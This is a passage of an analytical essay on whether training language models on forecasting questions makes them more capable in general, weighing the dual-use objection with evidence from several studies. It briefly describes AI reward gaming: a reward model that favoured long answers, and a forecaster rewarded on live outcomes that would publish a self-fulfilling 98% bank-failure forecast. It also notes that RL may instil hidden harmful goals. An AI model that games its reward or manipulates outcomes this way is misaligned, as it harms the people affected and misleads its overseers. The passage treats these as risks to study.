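Their main example of that is a finance model whose scores fell on tests from other fields. But on PubMedQA, a medical test with three possible answers, it scored 3.26% before the finance training and 1.28% after. Random guessing would score about 33%, so the model was probably failing to answer in the expected form both times.

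*REASONING GYM* (2025) reports much broader gains from training on a library of reasoning tasks with checkable answers. Training on algorithmic tasks raised algebra scores by 29.1% and geometry scores by 22.3%. Training on games raised algebra scores by 21.8%, although the models had improved little at the games themselves. Some of the gain may come from learning a format that the library's tasks share. Algebra, geometry and algorithms also all require exact, step-by-step work, so the results don't contradict those of Hu and colleagues.

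### Eight points on GPQA from a different kind of training

In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions about scientific and technical documents, rather than on mathematics or code. gpt-oss-120b wrote about 100,000 questions from the documents, each with five to ten weighted criteria for a good answer. Llama answered without seeing the source document. A smaller model that could see it scored each criterion, and the reward was the share of the total weight that the answer earned. If the criteria carry weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that fully meets the first and half meets the second earns 0.65.

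| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out questions, scored by rubric | 26.1% | 71.7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.5% | 85.4% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 50.1% | 52.9% |
| GPQA Main | 25.2% | 33.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.2% | 32.3% |

None of the training questions came from the four outside benchmarks. Bhattarai and colleagues used rubric scores, not GPQA scores, to choose which version of the trained model to report.

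The gains of eight to nine points on GPQA are still weaker evidence than they look. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25%, and the original model did no better. Diamond has only 198 questions, so the gain there is 16 more correct answers, or less than two standard errors if the scores before and after training are treated as independent. Diamond is also a subset of Main, so the two results overlap. The researchers made one training run and note that they did not measure how much results vary between runs.

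The model may also have already known the relevant science and learned to use it more carefully. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, training on mathematics alone raised Qwen's score on Diamond by 4.9 points, so a gain of this kind doesn't require training on science.

### Which tasks does forecasting resemble?

In these studies, gains spread most consistently between tasks that require similar reasoning. Mathematics and code help each other because both reward exact steps towards a definite answer. Forecasters weigh several imperfect sources to reach a probability, which is closer to the legal and medical questions on which gains spread least. This suggests that training on forecasting would mainly improve forecasting and similar tasks. The OpenForecaster experiments are consistent with this, since training on open-ended questions did not improve forecasts on yes-or-no questions.

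The account by Cheng and colleagues leads to a more specific prediction. In the supply-chain study by Lightning Rod Labs, training taught a model to rely on simple forecasting methods, such as extending a trend. That habit could help the model estimate how long a project will take but hurt it on questions whose answers follow from a rule.

Forecasting training will probably do little for mathematics or programming directly, although this is uncertain because knowledge-intensive training did improve mathematics. The effect on planning is harder to predict. Mathematics training helped Qwen on the planning benchmark ACPBench, perhaps because its questions have definite answers. Planning a negotiation has more in common with forecasting, since it involves uncertainty and other people's reactions, but none of these studies tested anything like it.

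### The starting model

Where Hu and colleagues tested several sizes of the same model, the gain inside the training subject grew 16.5% more with size than the gain outside it. This suggests that moving from an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model to a 100-billion-parameter one would mostly improve its forecasts, rather than its other abilities. Confidence in this should be low, because most of their models had 14 billion parameters or fewer, and frontier models are far larger.

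A model's earlier training probably matters more. Hu and colleagues gave two small models the same mathematics training. One, which DeepSeek had already trained to reason at length by imitating DeepSeek-R1, gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 elsewhere. The other, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, had no such earlier training and gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere. Hu and colleagues stress that the change in mathematics exceeded the change elsewhere by about five points in both models, and conclude that narrow gains are inherent to the method. For anyone worried about dangerous capabilities, though, the important difference is that scores outside mathematics fell in the first model and rose in the second.

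The other studies fit this pattern. Qwen3-14B-Base, which had no instruction training, gained on more outside benchmarks than Gemma did. The rubric-trained Llama scored no better than guessing on GPQA before that training. In such models, reinforcement learning may teach the general habit of working through a problem before answering, which helps with almost any task. A model that already has this habit can't get the same gain again.

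Most of the forecasting runs started from models that had already been instruction-trained, including Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.5-Air. This is the strongest reason to expect little general gain from these runs, but it deserves moderate confidence at most, because the models compared also differ in size, developer and training data. Researchers could isolate the effect of instruction training by training both Qwen3-14B-Base and an instruction-trained version of it on OpenForesight, a dataset close in size to the mathematics set, and testing both on the 18 benchmarks that Cheng and colleagues used.

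In the runs by Hu and colleagues, the gap between gains inside and outside the training domain widened during training and levelled off after about one full pass through the data. If forecasting behaves the same way, longer runs on the same questions would make a more specialised forecaster. Mixing tasks might work differently. The 5,000 programming problems made up about a tenth of Qwen's training set, yet they changed its planning score by six points. Adding a few thousand forecasting questions to a large mixture of other tasks could therefore have side effects that training on forecasting alone would not reveal, although the evidence for this is a single comparison.

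### A reward that is checkable but noisy

Another difference is how well the reward identifies good reasoning. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics and science questions with known answers, and another on a mixture that also included everyday chat requests. A reward model scored the chat answers. After equal training, the two copies did about equally well on reasoning benchmarks, but the copy trained only on questions with known answers scored 13.3 points lower on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended chat.

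Training on chat requests alone failed. The reward model gave higher scores to long answers, so the answers quickly grew longer without more substantial reasoning, and Zeng and colleagues stopped the run after about 150 steps.

Forecasting shares an advantage with mathematics, because a model cannot change the correct answer by writing more. But its reward is much noisier, so, all else being equal, each forecasting question probably improves other skills less than a mathematics question does. That seems fairly safe to conclude, but the size of the difference is unknown, because nobody has trained the same model on equal numbers of forecasting and mathematics questions and compared the results. Gains in calibration are a likely exception, as OpenForecaster's results on exams suggest.

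Rubric rewards, like those Chai and colleagues used to train a forecaster, can avoid the noise. The GPQA result suggests that gains from them can carry over to questions the model never trained on. If so, forecasters trained with rubrics would be more likely to gain in general ability than forecasters trained on outcomes alone. The evidence is thin, since Bhattarai and colleagues used a weaker starting model, graded answers about science instead of forecasts, and reported only one run.

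## The dual-use objection to building AI forecasters

The dual-use objection is that building AI forecasters may make AI systems more capable in general, and therefore more dangerous, even if it benefits the public. Many people who take this objection seriously also support the work.

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, invited proposals for AI forecasting and reasoning tools until at least 30 January 2026. According to a notice of the call, *Request for proposals AI for forecasting and sound reasoning*, it wanted models that ideally approach or exceed human forecasters, and tools that explain forecasts or help people use them. It planned to award $8–10 million, though it wrote that it had "seriously considered" the risk that such projects might accelerate AI capabilities, for instance by producing useful training data.

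*Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) discusses the same worry about AI tools in general. Some tools, such as automated negotiators, have little to do with AI progress. They could change its pace only by attracting investment, which would speed it up, or by drawing talented people away from other AI work, which would slow it down. Other tools could speed it up directly, as when automating research in one field helps to automate it in another. Forecasters could belong to either group, depending on whether forecasting skill carries over to other tasks.

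Some researchers hope that training models to forecast will make them more capable in general. Chandak and colleagues suggest that larger-scale training may improve abilities they connect with general intelligence. Lee and colleagues propose two ways to use forecasting in general AI systems. A developer could mix forecasting questions into a model's general training, so that it reasons about probabilities in all its work. Or a general agent could consult a separate forecaster when it needs a probability. Lee and colleagues list the risks of self-fulfilling predictions, manipulation, overreliance and bias, but not faster AI progress. If the mixed training worked as they hope, it would also confirm the first part of the objection.

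### A chain of three claims

The objection rests on three claims:

1. Training a model to forecast improves its general abilities.
2. Those abilities make it more dangerous, for example at running long cyber operations, automating AI research or persuading people.
3. Projects that build forecasters for the public good add noticeably to what the leading laboratories would do anyway.

All three claims have to hold. Someone who gave the first a 40% chance, the second 50% if the first holds, and the third 10% if both hold would give all three together a 2% chance. With illustrative numbers like these, a person can take each claim seriously and still think the objection weak. Even so, a small probability of a large harm can be enough to justify caution.

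### Does forecasting training improve general ability?

The best argument for the first claim is that forecasting gives developers an automatic reward for reasoning about almost any subject. Mathematics and code have clear answers but cover a narrow range of problems. Event questions cover wars, elections, products and court cases, where evidence is incomplete and sources disagree. Levy argues that this makes forecasting more general training than mathematics or code, and expects it to give a model a better long-term world model.

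Noise in the reward need not prevent this. Levy compares forecasting with ordinary language training, where a model sometimes loses reward for a good prediction because the next word was a typo. Developers make each update smaller as training goes on, and the errors average out. Forecasting has far fewer examples, however, which weakens the comparison. A trillion words of text contain about a trillion predictions to learn from. The largest question set in any of the forecasting runs described so far has about 110,000 questions, roughly nine million times fewer, and each answer is usually yes or no.

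The case against the claim that training models to forecast makes them more capable in general is mostly a lack of evidence for it. OpenForecaster became better calibrated on exams, but its reward may have caused that without improving its reasoning. AlphaBet learned to find articles that also helped other models, though only on forecasting questions. Most of these training runs also started from models that had already learned to reason at length, which may already have made the easiest general gains.

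However, training on mathematics raised one model's planning score by almost 12 points and lowered another's, so training unrelated to planning can still affect it. The claim is plausible for calibration and for searching the news, but it is a guess for planning and general reasoning, though a large training run could still show that it holds there too.

### Which dangerous abilities could benefit?

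**Cyber operations.** A long attack involves many choices between uncertain routes, so small improvements in judgement can add up. Suppose an attack has ten steps, each with one route that works 95% of the time and another that works 85% of the time. An agent that picks routes at random succeeds 35% of the time, while one that always picks the better route succeeds 60% of the time.

An AI agent attacking a computer network can often try a route and see whether it works, so prediction matters most when a failed attempt would alert the defenders. A model also learns little about computer networks from questions about elections and rocket launches. Defenders could use better forecasts too, for instance to decide which weakness to repair first.

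**AI research** is the strongest example for the second claim, because researchers have already trained a model to do part of the work. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which a model picked the better of two research ideas 77% of the time. If a laboratory had 100 pairs of ideas and could test only one from each pair, it would test the better idea in about 50 pairs by guessing and in about 77 with the model's help. Testing both ideas in every pair would find all 100, but would take twice as many experiments. Lee and colleagues want to train such a system on the results of its own experiments, so that each round of research improves the next choice.

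That model learned from pairs of research papers, not from news events. Lee and colleagues suggest writing more training questions about which papers will appear or become prominent, and note that one server receives about 20,000 new preprints each month. A team that wants to forecast public policy does not need such questions, so the choice of training questions may affect this risk more than the decision to train a forecaster.

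**Persuasion.** A campaign would like to know how a person's beliefs will change if they read one set of articles instead of another. A religious family could use such forecasts to choose the reading most likely to keep its children in the faith. These forecasts require predicting the effects of the persuader's own actions, which models rarely learn to do from questions about events.

However, new datasets could make forecasting models more useful for persuasion. Lee and colleagues propose using opinion polls as training data and personal blogs to forecast events in individuals' lives. A model that can predict one person's decisions from their past writing is much closer to a persuasion tool than a model that predicts election results is.

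The second claim is therefore strongest where the training questions resemble the dangerous task. A general improvement in judgement would probably help with all three tasks, but nobody has measured how much.

### Misuse without any general gain

Forecasting can also do harm even if training for it doesn't make models more capable in general. An authoritarian government could use it to anticipate protests, and a company could use it to learn more about its customers' future choices than the customers know. Evidence that forecasting skill stays narrow would not remove either use.

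In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Veniamin Veselovsky of the forecasting company Preseen says that AI forecasting tools can do good, but that he is "a little bit scared" that Russia or China may have better ones. He also says that hedge funds are usually the quickest buyers, and expects AI systems to dominate prediction markets so much that ordinary investors may no longer profit there. Mantic has worked for the British government and supplies a large American company with scenarios for how its sector might be regulated.

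Who benefits from AI forecasters depends on who has access to them. If a government and its critics both have good forecasts, the balance of power between them may barely change. Expensive or private forecasters would favour whoever already has money and data, which is a reason to have public projects that make their forecasts widely available.

### A forecaster that only answers questions

Levy thinks training language models to forecast is safer than turning them into agents that take actions. Developers are building agents partly because they have no good reward for better answers. Training on how real events turn out rewards a model for being right even when experts or users are wrong, which training on expert consensus or user preferences doesn't do. Levy argues that a very strong forecaster that can read but not act until it gives its answer could by itself solve most of humanity's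 problems, with less risk than an agent.

Training on past events adds a safety advantage because the outcome is already fixed, so a model can't earn reward by changing it. Live forecasts can affect the outcome. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if a trusted forecaster publishes 10%, but publishing 98% would start a run and raise the chance to 98%. Both forecasts would be accurate, but the expected Brier score, p(1 − p), is 0.09 for the first and about 0.02 for the second, and lower is better. A model rewarded on live outcomes would score better by publishing 98%, even though that would probably ruin the bank. Lee and colleagues raise the same general problem with predictions of a recession.

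Levy's argument has two problems. First, the safety comes from the restrictions around the model, and anyone who has the model can remove them. Chandak and colleagues released OpenForecaster's weights, so a user can connect it to any tools they like. Second, the strongest forecasters are already becoming agents, with skills that are useful for acting as well as for answering questions. By Levy's own account, progress sped up once the model could search and run code during training, and AlphaBet can make up to 200 tool calls per forecast.

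A developer could avoid some of this by writing a scaffold, a program that directs an existing model's research, instead of training a new model. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that reinforcement learning on behaviour is more likely to give a model hidden harmful goals than methods that put no direct pressure on its top-level planning. They also value scaffolded systems because people can see more of what the systems do. Scaffolds have helped more than outcome training in recent forecasting tournaments, so this choice may not reduce accuracy much. Other people could still adapt a good research scaffold to harmful projects, but the scaffold would not change the underlying model.

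### How small the published runs are

The third claim is about scale. Chandak and colleagues estimate that OpenForecaster's final reinforcement learning run took about 1,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to one high-end graphics processor running for 1,000 hours. They estimate that all their experiments together took about 20,000. AlphaBet's run of 62 hours on 136 processors comes to about 8,400 GPU-hours.

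For comparison, DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million GPU-hours, on a slightly weaker chip, for the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, the model that wrote OpenForecaster's training questions. That was a small amount of compute for its time. The last column below shows how long each amount of work would take a hypothetical lab with 100,000 processors if it could divide the work perfectly.

| Work | GPU-hours | Time on 100,000 processors |
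|---|---|---|
| OpenForecaster, final run | 1,000 | 36 seconds |
| AlphaBet, training run | 8,400 | 5 minutes |
| OpenForecaster, all experiments | 20,000 | 12 minutes |
| DeepSeek-V3, final run | 2.8 million | 28 hours |

OpenForecaster's final run cost about $2,500 and all the experiments about $50,000, assuming a rental price of $2.50 per GPU-hour. Building the training and test questions cost another $3,000. Levy's training cost a few thousand dollars.

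Even the whole of Coefficient Giving's call is small by this measure. If the leading laboratories together spend $10 billion a year on making models generally more capable, which is probably an underestimate, a $10 million grant programme equals 0.1% of their spending. If every grant went entirely to general capabilities and each dollar achieved as much as a laboratory's dollar, a year's progress would arrive about nine hours sooner. To bring it forward by a month, each grant dollar would have to achieve more than 80 times as much as a laboratory's dollar.

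### The recipe and the open data

Research on a small budget can produce ideas with much larger effects. A laboratory has no use for an 8-billion-parameter forecaster, but it could apply the same method to a much larger model. Chandak and colleagues published their code, data and model so that others could build on them. Their final run used only a twentieth of their total computing, and most of the rest went on finding out what works. A laboratory that follows their published method can skip nearly all of that experimentation.

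The recipe includes details that are easy to get wrong, such as removing leaked answers and rewarding accuracy as well as the Brier score. Yes-or-no questions also have to go in separate batches, because mixing 2,000 of them with 52,000 open-ended ones would leave fewer than ten in each batch of 256. Any laboratory that trains models to state probabilities could also use Bereket and Leskovec's correction to GRPO.

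Most of the forecasting groups took their training method, GRPO, from DeepSeek's published work on mathematics. A forecasting method could spread in the opposite direction, from small public projects to large laboratories.

This is the best argument for the third claim, but several facts weaken it:

- The data is already old, since OpenForesight's questions end in April 2025.
- The data is cheap to replace. A laboratory could write its own questions from recent news for a few thousand dollars.
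- Laboratories may have better material. Reuters and the Associated Press block the public web archive that Chandak and colleagues used, but a company could pay for access.
- The main ingredients already came from laboratories, including the algorithm and the models that wrote and checked the questions.

A competent team could probably work out most of the recipe in weeks or months without help, so publishing it saves them roughly that much time. This estimate is a judgement that has not been tested. If it is right, publication matters only when the gains in general capability are large enough for a few weeks or months to make a difference.

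This puts the first and third claims in tension. If forecasting training produced large general gains, laboratories would have a strong reason to try it, and outside projects would add little. If the gains were small, the training would not speed up AI progress much. The worrying case is one where a public project shows laboratories a large gain they had missed.

A clear positive result would therefore be more useful to a laboratory than any released dataset. Laboratories could use the experiments that might settle the first claim, such as comparing a forecaster with a copy trained on quiz questions, to decide whether a large run is worth paying for. A group that found a large effect on planning would have a reason to show the result to its funder and to independent safety researchers before publishing the method. But if every result stayed private, outsiders could not check whether the worry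 is justified.

### Do laboratories train on forecasting questions?

No leading laboratory appears to have said publicly that it trained a released frontier model on resolved forecasting questions. The clearest known case of a laboratory's involvement is Thinking Machines Lab, which published a forecasting tutorial, invested in Mantic, and gave Chandak and colleagues research credits for its training service. These actions show that the company promotes forecasting training, but not that it trains its own general models this way.

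Other signs are weaker. Lee and colleagues' paper has four authors, two of whom work at Google DeepMind, but those two took part only as advisers. The ForecastBench entries from Google DeepMind and xAI show that the companies are interested in measuring forecasting, but not that they train models to do it. The laboratories' silence about their training tasks is poor evidence either way.

Levy believes that AI labs are not yet training models to forecast, because a few thousand dollars of targeted training seemed to improve forecasting more than two years of general progress did. That comparison is doubtful, and even if it is right, a lab might have trained on some forecasting questions and gained little.

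Metaculus's leaderboard of general models could give outsiders indirect evidence that a laboratory had begun training on resolved questions. The laboratory's next model might forecast much better there than its scores on other benchmarks would predict. One such jump would not prove it, because general ability and forecasting scores are only moderately related, but a lasting gap between one company's models and the rest would be hard to explain otherwise.

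Commercial demand suggests that someone will soon train models to forecast. The Straits Times reports that Mantic's customers already use its forecasts in trading decisions, and that Preseen's co-founder turned $35 into $1.9 million on Kalshi in seven months. Levy expects more AI models to be trained to forecast over the coming years. If so, a public project could at most make this happen sooner.

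### Weighing a speed-up against the benefits

When a tool might speed up AI progress, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt propose comparing the benefit of having the tool earlier with how much better prepared the world would be if nobody pursued the tool and AI progress came later. The result depends heavily on the size of the speed-up. If a project made good public forecasts available a year earlier and brought AI progress forward by a day, it would be worthwhile unless one more day of preparation were worth more than that year of forecasts. If it brought AI progress forward by several months, the answer would be much less clear.

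The case for the benefits is partly about timing. Qureshi (2025), in *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, argues that advanced AI could compress a century of progress into a decade, leaving people less time to make more important decisions. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* adds that speeding up protective abilities even slightly may matter if they arrive before dangerous ones. By the same reasoning, an unwanted speed-up could mean a dangerous ability arrives before its safeguards.

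The dual-use objection is weaker if others would build AI forecasters anyway, but that possibility is also the strongest reason to doubt the benefits of building them. In *AI for societal decision making*, the post that introduces Qureshi's article, Zershaaneh lists as a pitfall that someone else might have built such tools anyway. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt similarly warn that market forces and better technology can outweigh the effect of an outside effort. A supporter can't argue that a project is too small to affect the AI laboratories and also assume that it will greatly change how soon good forecasts exist.

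Supporters can still answer this by choosing work that companies neglect. Hedge funds already pay for price forecasts, but few customers will pay for early warnings about pandemics or a public record of each AI system's accuracy. Such work can greatly improve public decisions while contributing almost nothing to a laboratory's general training. By contrast, a new training method for a general model benefits the public only after other people build products from it, and any general gain goes first to whoever can afford the largest training run.

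Better judgement might also make AI developers more careful. An organisation that forecasts well should foresee accidents as well as profits, and so should the governments and rivals that could restrain it. Acceleration would be the main effect only if developers used forecasts to build stronger systems while ignoring the safety risks identified in the same forecasts. That could happen if laboratories adopt the tools much faster than everyone else, or if competition leaves them little room to act on a warning.

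A project could use its own forecaster to decide whether to continue, stopping if it predicts more harm than good, but nobody could check that forecast because nobody can observe the world in which the project stopped. The forecaster would therefore have no track record on such questions, and its developers would benefit from a favourable answer. Narrower questions would be more useful, such as whether a leading laboratory will report using the project's method within a year, because the project can check the answers and change its publication policy if the forecasts turn out to be right.
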